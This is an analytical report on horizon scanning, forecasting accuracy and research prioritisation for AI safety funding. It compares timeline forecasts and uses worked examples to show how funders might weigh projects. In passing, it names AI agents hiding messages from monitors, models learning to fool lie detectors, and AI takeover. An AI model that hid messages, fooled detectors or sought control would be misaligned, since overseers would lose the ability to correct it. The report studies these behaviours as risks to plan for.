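A few technologies are mentioned constantly and a great many hardly ever. Traditional methods are likely to catch the popular ones already, so the committee wanted a system that would also catch the rarely mentioned ones, where the surprises are. A panel that asks 30 experts for three nominations each will mostly hear about popular technologies unless the organisers push hard for others. Japan's surveys had no topics naming AI in 2010 and 29 in 2019, which shows how quickly a rarely mentioned subject can become popular.

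The National Academies committee reviewed one existing forecasting exercise and found its forecast insightful but not particularly surprising. The forecast covered mostly well-understood technologies, with too little on wild cards and knock-on effects. The committee also wanted more signposts, meaning observable events that would show which future was arriving. For a scan item like "AI agents that hide messages from their monitors", a signpost might be the first case outside a laboratory. Someone has to keep watching for it after the workshop ends, and a one-off panel has no means of doing that.

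Like many scanning practitioners, the National Research Council cared less about whether a forecast was accurate than about whether people could act on it. There is little evidence on whether updating forecasts continuously makes them more accurate. TechCast, an online system that pools volunteer experts' forecasts, reports that at a ten-year horizon its forecast dates move by about three years in one direction and one year in the other. That would be far more accurate than the forecasts in most of the studies above, but TechCast's founder published the figures, and the system apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when each technology had arrived. Continuous updating at least lets people correct a mistake like the one about Dolly within weeks, instead of waiting five years for the next survey.

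### What forecasters expected of AI in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-range questions. Participants worked through four stages, and the tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants could not update their forecasts after 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

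By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that each group had put on what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
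| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this raised all four results. It is therefore fairer to say that both groups made one large mistake, and that the superforecasters made a larger one. Treating the outcomes as independent would exaggerate how wrong both groups were, since the superforecasters' figures would then imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

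The experts may have been more accurate than the superforecasters about AI because experts tend to be optimistic about progress in their own field, rather than because they understood AI better. Experts also expected more progress on climate technology than the superforecasters did, but this made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

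Across all the resolved questions, experts in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical member of each group did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or figures that move slowly, which suits simple rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still did not beat extending the trend.

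This supports using a panel's median when a panel has to forecast. It also suggests that organisers should start with the trend line where one exists, and ask panellists why they would depart from it. Many scan items have too little data for a trend line. Forecasters can plot the length of task that an AI agent completes unaided, but nobody has ten years of data on whether agents bargain with one another.

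### Accuracy didn't settle the big disagreement

In the tournament, the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about various long-term risks were all close to zero, so accuracy on the short-range questions did not show who was right about the largest risks. There were only 38 questions, and only a few concerned AI, so a real connection could have gone undetected. For now, though, a funder has no good reason to give more weight to panellists' views on catastrophe because they are good at forecasting next year's benchmark results.

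The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together a much smaller panel of 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. Some tournament questions will also resolve by then, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

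A priority-setting workshop that mixed these two groups could report a median between their views that few participants believed. In that case, the organisers would do better to publish both groups' rankings and show which projects appear on both.

### AI systems as forecasters

Organisers can now also ask AI systems to forecast. Researchers usually compare forecasters by their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on the benchmark ForecastBench and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

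By July 2026 AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But such comparisons can only rank forecasters against one another, since a high hit rate on easy questions means little, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out. Forecasters can also see a prediction market's price on some ForecastBench questions. *The copier line* reports that of 527 forecasters, human and machine, 442 did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it, so a system could do quite well on those questions by copying the price.

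For a horizon scan, the bigger limitation is that the forecasts tested were short-range. In spring 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, all about events due between January and May. A typical question asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Systems that match superforecasters on short-range questions should be useful for the dated forecasts behind a shortlist, and they cost far less than a panel. But nobody yet knows how well they forecast ten years ahead, and the superforecasters they match were wrong by a wide margin about the last burst of AI progress.

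### Which way the errors ran

Mullins concluded that long-range forecasts are as likely to put an event too early as too late, and Fye and colleagues found the same. But Mullins could measure timing errors only for the 236 forecasts whose events had happened. Many of the others were too optimistic, predicting things that still hadn't arrived. Counting them would shift the overall results towards predictions that were too early.

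Forecasts of AI have also predicted progress too early. The 1964 RAND panel expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. In 1992, Japanese experts expected that by 2009 software-checking tools would make it possible to write large programs quickly and without errors. These predictions are too few and too vague to show how often forecasters overestimate AI, but they do show that people don't always underestimate it.

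Forecasters in the tournament made the opposite error on AI and underestimated its progress. This evidence is more recent and far more precise, but it comes from one group of people at one time, and all four errors concern test scores. It doesn't show that forecasters also underestimated how quickly companies would adopt AI or governments would regulate it. The climate questions suggest that people can easily overestimate progress on anything that depends on construction and money.

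An AI safety panel should therefore probably ask separately when a model will first be able to do something and when many people will use it for that. Panellists who have learned that technology usually arrives late may be right about widespread use but badly wrong about when the capability first appears. Four questions are too few to justify a fixed correction, such as halving every estimate. But organisers should be careful about dropping topics as too distant, a judgement that also affects which research has to start first. If they had used the tournament's forecasts in 2022 and kept only developments given at least a 10% chance by mid-2025, they would have dropped the gold-level mathematics result, whichever group's forecasts they used.

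## Scans that were used to choose research

Even a correct forecast isn't enough for a funder to decide what to study, and scanning practitioners mostly accept this. They advise panels to judge issues on fairly factual grounds, such as how likely a development is by a given date. The people who will use the list then decide separately which issues matter most, based on their own values.

Several groups have nevertheless used scanning methods to pick research questions directly. Their lists have been popular, but hardly anyone has checked whether the chosen questions were worth more than the rejected ones. The best evidence on this comes from grant review, where experts seem able to spot weak proposals but not to rank good ones.

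### One panel, two lists

Kark, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Priority Questions and Horizon Scanning for Conservation*, describe an Israeli project that combined choosing research questions with horizon scanning. In May 2011, 26 experts met for two days. They chose 45 research questions whose answers would most help conservation in Israel, and eight topics likely to become serious in 10 to 25 years. The table compares these two lists with each other, and compares a global list of questions with a global scan published a year later. A question or topic could fall under several subjects or none.

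| Subject | Israel, questions | Israel, scan | Global, questions | Global, scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 4% | 25% | 20% | 47% |
| Marine systems | 11% | 38% | 11% | 53% |
| Benefits people get from ecosystems | 11% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Solutions to a problem | 76% | 50% | 57% | 40% |

The Israeli scan had only eight topics, so its 25% for climate change means two topics. But the global lists differ in the same directions. A funder who turned the scan topics directly into calls for proposals would have spent more on climate and oceans, and less on solutions, than the panel's own research questions implied.

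The question lists from different countries look more consistent. Across ten categories, the shares in the Israeli list correlate at 0.94 with those in the global list, but the two lists were not independent. The Israeli organisers had added 56 questions adapted from three published lists to their candidates, including 23 from the global list. Two of the ten categories also cover most questions on both lists, because they record only whether a question describes a problem or deals with solutions. Without those two, the correlation falls to about 0.78. The correlation also compares only the share of questions in each category, so two lists could give the same share to rivers without having any river questions in common.

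### Eighty questions for Antarctica

The Antarctic scan is probably the closest precedent for the funder's plan, because its organisers wanted research priorities from the start. *A roadmap for Antarctic and Southern Ocean science* (2014) describes how the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research, an international body, looked for the questions that researchers should address over the next two decades and beyond.

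The organisers chose participants with unusual care. Anyone could nominate people online, and 510 names were put forward. A steering committee of 25 voted to cut these to 115, then filled 50 places, taking into account discipline, country, gender and career stage. The committee members also attended, so a third of the 75 participants had chosen the rest.

The organisers also accepted questions from anyone, and received 866. They had asked for specific questions with factual answers that a research team could reach through an achievable study. This rule, which ordinary horizon scans don't have, works as a rough first check on tractability. In AI safety, "How will AI change society?" would fail it, while "Does training a model against a lie detector make it more honest, or just better at fooling the detector?" would probably pass.

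The meeting in New Zealand began with 955 entries, including late additions and some questions listed under two topics. Participants cut these to 249 on the first day, 162 on the second and 80 on the third. For the first two days they worked in parallel sessions and voted questions into gold, silver and bronze groups. On the last day everyone voted together.

Quotas partly determined which questions survived. Most first-day sessions could keep 24 questions, but the session on the atmosphere and space could keep 33 because people had submitted so many on those subjects. Quotas keep some balance between fields, but adjusting them this way favours fields that submit many questions, so a large branch of AI safety with many students could win extra places. Participants also chose which first-day sessions to attend, so most of them presumably voted on their own specialities.

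### Checking what the questions would need

COMNAP, the council of managers of national Antarctic programmes, then ran a second project to work out what it would take to answer the 80 questions. *Delivering 21st century Antarctic and Southern Ocean science*, by Kennicutt, Kim and colleagues, reports the results. One open survey, with more than 400 responses, asked which technologies the research needed most. Another, with more than 250, asked about feasibility and cost. Sixty people then met in groups, each led by one scientist and one expert from a national programme. The participants included logistics specialists, who know whether a ship can reach a site in winter.

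The groups recorded whether each technology already existed or was one to three, three to six, or more than six years away. They also found that very different fields needed many of the same things, such as long-lasting power supplies for unattended instruments and faster data links. A panel that scores research questions one at a time is unlikely to notice these shared needs, because they aren't research questions themselves. A similar check in AI safety might find that a dozen lines of work all depend on outside researchers getting access to companies' strongest models. Paying for or negotiating that access could then be a better use of money than any single project on the list.

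The second project has limits as a model for the funder. Its cost estimates were qualitative survey answers, and it aimed to find out what the chosen questions required, not to rank them again by value for money. A very expensive question could therefore stay in the final 80, while a cheap one that had narrowly missed the list could not be added. Kennicutt and colleagues also list seven challenges for Antarctic science, but the project addressed only four, leaving out staffing, energy and long-term funding. An AI safety version should include staffing, because a topic that only five people in the world can work on may not be able to use another $10 million.

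COMNAP's *Antarctic Roadmap Challenges* (2016) concludes that researchers can follow the science roadmap only if several major challenges are dealt with, including access to the continent. National programmes have since used the scan and its follow-up to set goals and guide investment. This shows that funders found both projects useful, which can't be said of most scans, but nobody has shown that the 80 questions chosen were better than the hundreds rejected.

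A funder could do a version that takes much less work. For *Priority questions for the next decade of blue carbon science*, a paper on carbon stored in coastal and marine ecosystems, experts rated the top ten questions as low, medium or high on timescale, complexity, cost and policy relevance. This might take each expert an hour. But they rated only the questions that had already been chosen, so a low cost couldn't help a question reach the top ten. Collecting ratings for the whole shortlist before the final vote would make more sense.

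Some organisers do not rank questions at all. *One hundred research questions in conservation physiology* lists its questions in no order of importance, on the grounds that priorities vary between regions, issues and the people who act on them. That is honest, but it gives a funder with money for three projects little help in choosing them.

### The 100 conservation questions, ten years later

In 2008 a workshop of conservation scientists and practitioners, most of them from organisations in western Europe and North America, agreed on 100 questions whose answers would do the most for conservation worldwide. By July 2016, 229 publications had cited the list, 70 of them to justify research on one of its topics. Some of those researchers may have chosen their topics because of the list, while others may have been planning the work anyway and cited the list because it was convenient.

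*Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* measured how relevant the questions were and how much research effort they had received. For relevance, 222 conservation scientists and practitioners each scored ten randomly chosen questions from 1 to 10, so each question got about 22 scores. For research effort, the researchers counted review articles published since 2009. They read the titles and abstracts of 6,934 articles their searches found and judged 2,142 pertinent to one of the questions.

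Relevance and effort correlated at only 0.29. Squaring this gives 0.08, so relevance accounts for about 8% of the variation in effort. Questions about fresh water scored among the highest for relevance but had few review articles. Climate change scored high on both measures.

The reviewers called a question a knowledge gap if it fell in the upper half for relevance and the lower half for effort, and they found 21 among the 100 conservation questions. If the two measures had been unrelated, about 25 questions would have met this definition by chance. With a correlation of 0.29, the expected number is about 20. The count therefore adds almost no information beyond the correlation, though knowing which 21 questions qualified could still be useful to a funder.

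Researchers may have avoided the 21 questions because the fieldwork was expensive, the data didn't exist, or no funder had read the list, so their neglect doesn't show that the workshop chose badly. *Conservation Research Is Not Happening Where It Is Most Needed* (Wilson, Auerbach and colleagues, 2016) found that the world's most biodiverse countries get comparatively little conservation research, so effort in this field is a poor guide to need. Neglect can be a reason to fund a question, since the first good study of a subject often teaches more than the fiftieth. Nor do many review articles on a question show that it was well chosen, since it may already have been fashionable.

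A proper test would check whether answering the workshop's questions changed how anyone managed a river or a reserve. It would also need to include the questions the workshop rejected, for the same reason that the ten-year review of the first conservation scan needed the rejected issues. The 2018 assessment did neither, and it describes itself as a preliminary first step.

Its most useful result for AI safety may be that respondents gave higher relevance scores to questions on subjects they knew. Questions about new technology were by far the least familiar and got the lowest relevance scores. The reviewers then gave more weight to scores from people who knew the subject, assuming they were better judges of it. This weighting could just as easily have made the bias worse, though it hardly changed the results. An AI safety panel with eight interpretability researchers and one hardware security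 specialist would probably rate interpretability highly whether or not it deserved the funding.

### Scans that looked for research methods

Many AI safety topics are methods, such as ways to read a model's internal computations. *A scoping review of horizon scanning approaches* (O'Connor, Eastaugh and colleagues, 2025) searched for scans in any field that had tried to identify new research methods. Of the 727 records screened, five studies fully qualified, all in environmental, ecological or earth science. Another 13 partly qualified because they reported methods while looking for something else, such as emerging issues.

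The five scans were not much like workshops. Four relied on literature reviews. Only one asked experts to score a list of candidates, and it did so without holding a meeting. None clearly reported how its authors decided what to leave out, or mentioned any plan to update its findings or evaluate its process.

More than five scans may have been used to choose research, because the review deliberately excluded exercises that looked for research questions rather than methods, as the Antarctic scan did. The count is also small partly because vague reporting made it hard for O'Connor and colleagues to decide which scans qualified. Still, a funder who wants to copy an established procedure for spotting promising methods won't find one in the review.

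### A scoring system from child health

Health funders have a method that fits their decision more closely. In 2005 the World Bank paid the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) to develop a way of setting research priorities. Rudan (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, counts more than 50 published uses since then.

The organisers first decide whose health they care about, which diseases and places to cover, how soon they want results, and how much risk the funder will accept. They then collect research ideas of roughly equal breadth. A "research option" is about five years' work, while a "research question" would fit a single paper. Keeping the breadth similar should stop a panel from comparing a whole field with one experiment, which is a common fault in lists of AI safety topics. Ideas also fall into four types: measuring a problem, delivering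 existing treatments better, improving those treatments, and discovering new ones.

Experts then judge every idea by email against five standard criteria:

- **Answerability:** could researchers answer the question?
- **Effectiveness:** would the answer lead to something that works?
- **Deliverability:** could people actually put it into use?
- **Burden reduction:** how much disease could it prevent at most?
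- **Equity:** would it help disadvantaged people too?

For each criterion, experts say only whether the idea is likely to meet it. The score is the percentage who are optimistic. The experts never discuss the ideas or see each other's answers first. Rudan considers this an improvement on Delphi, which gives the organisers and strong personalities many chances to sway the result. Rudan led the development of CHNRI and isn't a neutral judge, but the objection to Delphi is reasonable.

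In the usual scan, panellists combine several criteria in their heads and submit one number. Scoring each criterion separately avoids this problem and also reveals disagreements about values rather than facts. In one comparison, people at an international child health conference gave most weight to whether research was answerable, deliverable and sustainable, while a South African group gave most weight to equity.

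How organisers combine the scores still matters a great deal. They usually average them, sometimes with weights. But the first three criteria are steps in a chain, and research that fails at any step does no good. If the scores were probabilities, with each one conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, it would make more sense to multiply them. Here are two invented AI safety projects:

| | Answerable | Effective | Deliverable | Average | Multiplied |
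|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical guarantees that would make models far too slow to sell | 95% | 95% | 20% | 70% | 18% |
| A cheaper monitor for AI agents | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 27% |

The guarantees have the higher average, but the monitor is about one and a half times as likely to do some good. CHNRI scores aren't really probabilities, though. If every expert thinks an idea has a 60% chance of working, they will all call it likely and it will score 100. An AI safety organiser who wanted to multiply would have to ask experts for probabilities directly.

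The standard criteria also leave out neglectedness. Rudan's list of optional criteria includes cost and whether the research fills a key gap, and a funder could add both. The burden criterion is harder to fix. Health researchers can often measure how many children die of pneumonia, but experts would have to guess how many people a badly aligned AI system will harm in 2035, and a few large guesses could decide the whole ranking.

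Rudan stresses that CHNRI gives funders information about many options, much like the information a stock market investor has about companies, and doesn't tell them where to invest. This limit is sensible, but investors can later check whether the companies made money. Rudan's account of the method includes no test of whether high-scoring ideas succeeded, and leaves questions about the method's validity to later experiments.

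### Can experts tell which research will pay off?

Funding agencies have unintentionally run a similar test for decades, because they keep reviewers' scores and anyone can look up what the funded researchers published.

*Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) reports the most favourable result. It covers more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. Among these grants, a reviewers' score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The association persisted when the analysis controlled for the applicants' track records and institutions, so the reviewers apparently knew something they couldn't have learned from a CV.

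Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity* and reached the opposite conclusion. They looked only at the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, and found that scores within that group did little to separate productive grants from unproductive ones. Both papers can be right, because reviewers may be able to tell a good proposal from a mediocre one without being able to tell which of two good ones is better. Agencies that fund only a tenth or a fifth of applications mostly have to choose between good proposals.

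Neither paper could show what the rejected applicants would have achieved with the money, and citations measure attention more than value.

Reviewers don't agree with each other very well either. For *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon sent 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already judged to new reviewers. The new scores would have reversed roughly a quarter of the decisions, compared with about half for a coin toss. In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (2018), Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications and found that two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than their scores for different ones. But all 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the study only tested how well reviewers agree about strong applications. Its result fits the reanalysis by Fang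 and colleagues.

One clear advantage of a scanning panel over grant reviewers is its size. About three people typically give detailed scores to an NIH application, while about 25 people score each item in a scan. If the reviewers' errors were independent, going from three scores to 25 would cut the typical error of the average by a factor of √(25/3), or nearly three. More scores would not reduce errors that the whole panel shares, such as enthusiasm for one technique.

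Forecasts of experimental results show the same benefit from averaging. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academics to predict how 15 kinds of payment or encouragement would affect people doing a dull typing task. The average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Accuracy was unrelated to academic rank, citations or field. The experts were better than non-experts at predicting the size of the effects but not at ranking the 15 treatments, and ranking is a priority panel's main job.

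Experts can also predict fairly well which published findings will replicate. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen replicated, and researchers betting in a prediction market had largely predicted which ones would. But these forecasters knew exactly what each experiment would involve. A panel that scores "oversight of AI agents" has to guess what several years of work that hasn't been planned yet might find, and then how valuable those findings would be.

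If AI safety experts are no better at judging research than medical reviewers, a funder can reasonably drop the topics that a panel scores lowest. Small differences in score among the top dozen probably mean very little. A funder would do better to choose between those topics by finding out what each would cost and who already funds it, which often takes only a phone call.

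## How uncertain timelines change which research comes first

A funder choosing from a shortlist has to judge whether each topic would produce results in time, as well as what it would cost. Safety research helps only if researchers finish it before companies build the systems it is meant to make safe, and nobody knows when that will be. Two panellists who agree on everything else about two projects can still rank them in opposite orders if one expects those systems in two years and the other in ten. In late 2026, well-informed forecasters' estimates differed by more than eight years.

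### Two projects and three dates

To estimate what a project is worth, list the dates when the critical AI systems might arrive. For each date, multiply the probability of that date by the chance that the work is usable by then, and by the benefit if it is. Then add up the results:

value = Σ p(t) × c(t) × b

Here p(t) is the probability of arrival at date t, c(t) is the chance that the work is usable by then, and b is the benefit. Take two invented projects:

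| | Benefit | Usable in 2 years | Usable in 5 years | Usable in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A better monitor for today's AI agents | 2 | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| B. A way to verify what a model is aiming for | 6 | 5% | 20% | 70% |

Someone who puts 60% on arrival in two years, 30% on five and 10% on ten gets 2 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 1.68 for A and 6 × (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.96 for B. With weights of 10%, 30% and 60% instead, A's score hardly changes, rising to 1.78, while B's triples to 2.91. If the five-year weight stays at 30%, B scores higher than A when the two-year weight is below about 41%.

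If panellists don't state their timelines, the organiser can't tell how those timelines affected their rankings. One panellist may rank B first because they expect AI to arrive late, while another may expect it early but think B is nearly finished. Both give B the same score, but evidence about AI progress could change only the first panellist's ranking.

Combining the scores can make things worse. If half the panel holds each set of weights, A and B each come first on half the score sheets, and the panel reports a tie. But B is worth more under the average weights of 35/30/35, at about 1.94 compared with 1.73 for A.

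Telling everyone to assume the median date doesn't help either. With the averaged weights, the median arrival is five years away, and at five years A is worth 1.8 and B 1.2. The panel would therefore choose A, although B is worth more by its own figures when all the dates are counted, because about three-quarters of B's value comes from the 35% chance of having ten years. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) warns more generally that a planner who acts on a single year can neither hedge against early arrival nor take advantage of a late one.

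### How far apart forecasters were

Some of the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

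The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed several other forecasters that month. He spoke to the head of the Alignment Research Center in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), and brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports some of the slower forecasts, from a standing panel called LEAP.

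| Forecaster | Date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
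| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Ord | March 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | Median of 2038 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panel members agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. The rows describe different events, so part of the spread comes from differing definitions. The AI Futures Project and Christiano also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI progress. The LEAP figure is slower than it looks because the typical expert gave only an 80% chance that the event would happen before 2100, which implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. But the LEAP experts answered before the autumn's evidence came out, and *Recent AI progress wasn’t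 overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that forecasters had tended to underestimate AI over the previous 18 months.

Even allowing for all that, the disagreement is easily large enough to reverse the ranking of A and B. Anyone who shares the AI Futures Project's view would assign well over 41% probability to the two-year date and choose A, while the LEAP experts would assign most of their probability to ten years or more and choose B.

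Individual forecasters are unsure too. In the forecast that Ord reproduces, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then and a 10% chance that it would arrive after about 2050. Ord's own 80% interval is 3 to 100 years.

### The case for urgency

The case for concentrating on early dates depends on how likely they are and on how much good the work would do if they turned out to be right. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls the second factor "leverage". If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on the problem and the risk of AI taking over is probably higher, so each extra researcher may reduce that risk by more.

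A commenter on Ord's essay adds that safety measures are easier to design for a world that still looks like the present one. The commenter also expects work aimed at early arrival to stay useful if AI comes late, and thinks work aimed at late arrival would be less useful if AI comes early.

Project A's figures rest on this assumption, since its benefit is 2 whenever AI arrives. That may be too generous, because a monitor built for the agents of 2026 might do little for those of 2036, which could run on a completely different design. If A's benefit at ten years were only 0.5, its value on the 10/30/60 weights would fall from 1.78 to 0.97. Ord similarly argues that the prospect of late arrival should make people less keen on approaches that depend on today's companies, governments and technology.

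### The case for slow work

Some of the most valuable things a funder can pay for take years, such as foundational research, PhDs, new organisations and new research fields. Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Ord gave a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI would arrive first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. That is a small loss if the book was several times better than the next option. Ord guesses that when someone's best option before allowing for timelines takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for them.

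The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the 1 in 5 estimate. If the chance of arrival within five years were 60%, the book would keep only 40% of its value.

If advanced AI arrives later, a field also has more time to grow. Forethought says that the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow by a factor of 2.1 to 6 between 2027 and 2035.

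Forethought gives different advice to researchers and funders. Experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably plan for AI arriving early, because people will be scarcer than money. Funders should plan for arrival closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. This advice covers work to prevent an AI takeover. For work on making the future go well if there is no takeover, Forethought tentatively favours even later dates.

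Part of the case rests on an estimate that a future without AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if full automation of AI research came in 2035 than if it came in 2027. That number deserves very little weight. For the 2027 case, one researcher put the chance that people with good enough values would hold power at 57%, and another put it at 16%. Forethought admits that it could have reached the opposite answer on a different day. The estimate also deliberately leaves out the probability of each date. A funder with 1.5 times as much leverage in the 2035 case should still put 2027 first if 2027 is twice as likely.

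### Splitting the money

A funder making several grants doesn't have to choose one date. In the simple model, though, splitting the money makes sense only if returns diminish, because otherwise the best project should get all of it.

Suppose the figures for A and B are what the first $1 million buys, and a second $1 million on the same project does half as much good. The table shows what $2 million would achieve.

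| Weights on 2, 5 and 10 years | All on A | All on B | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 2.52 | 1.44 | **2.64** |
| 35/30/35 | 2.60 | 2.90 | **3.67** |
| 10/30/60 | 2.67 | 4.37 | **4.69** |

Splitting the money does the most good in every row, so people with opposite views on timelines could still agree on the grants. But if the second million did 80% as much good as the first, people at either extreme would do better to fund only their preferred topic. A panel could learn more by asking how much money each topic can use well than by debating timelines further.

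Ord wants governments and universities to hedge much more against AI arriving early, but suspects that people already working on AI safety may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. Another commenter on the essay disagrees, having seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon. Nobody seems to have broken down the field's spending by the arrival date it is aimed at, so it is hard to say who is right. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord accepted that work aimed at early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but still favoured a balanced portfolio.

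Some projects don't fit the model because they would change AI timelines. Lifland and colleagues think an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, is now incredibly urgent. A successful pause would make almost every slow project on a shortlist more valuable. A panel that scores topics one at a time would miss this effect.

### How much AI speeds up research

The November forecasts changed mainly because of one report. METR, a research group that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models have been improving on well-specified tasks at around twice their earlier rate. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval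 of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74). Even in the most aggressive version of their model, from August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

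The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks why this isn't the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), arriving later. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the late-2025 acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right about the rest, progress would continue at the new pace without speeding up further.

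OpenAI's data show a more dramatic change but are weaker evidence of its cause. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied how well 13 OpenAI models predict unseen code before their later training. Since February 2026 the error has been falling by 0.156 a year, compared with 0.022 before. A forum user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure also leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Two broader indices of capability, one from the research group Epoch AI, show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*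 (2026), METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

Estimates for programmers alone vary just as widely. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times and a survey of Anthropic staff whose estimates averaged 4 times. METR thinks its figure is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part, while Anthropic's employees probably overestimate. Faster coding speeds up the whole job by less. If a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes that four times as fast, the week's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of a week, a speed-up of 1.6 times.

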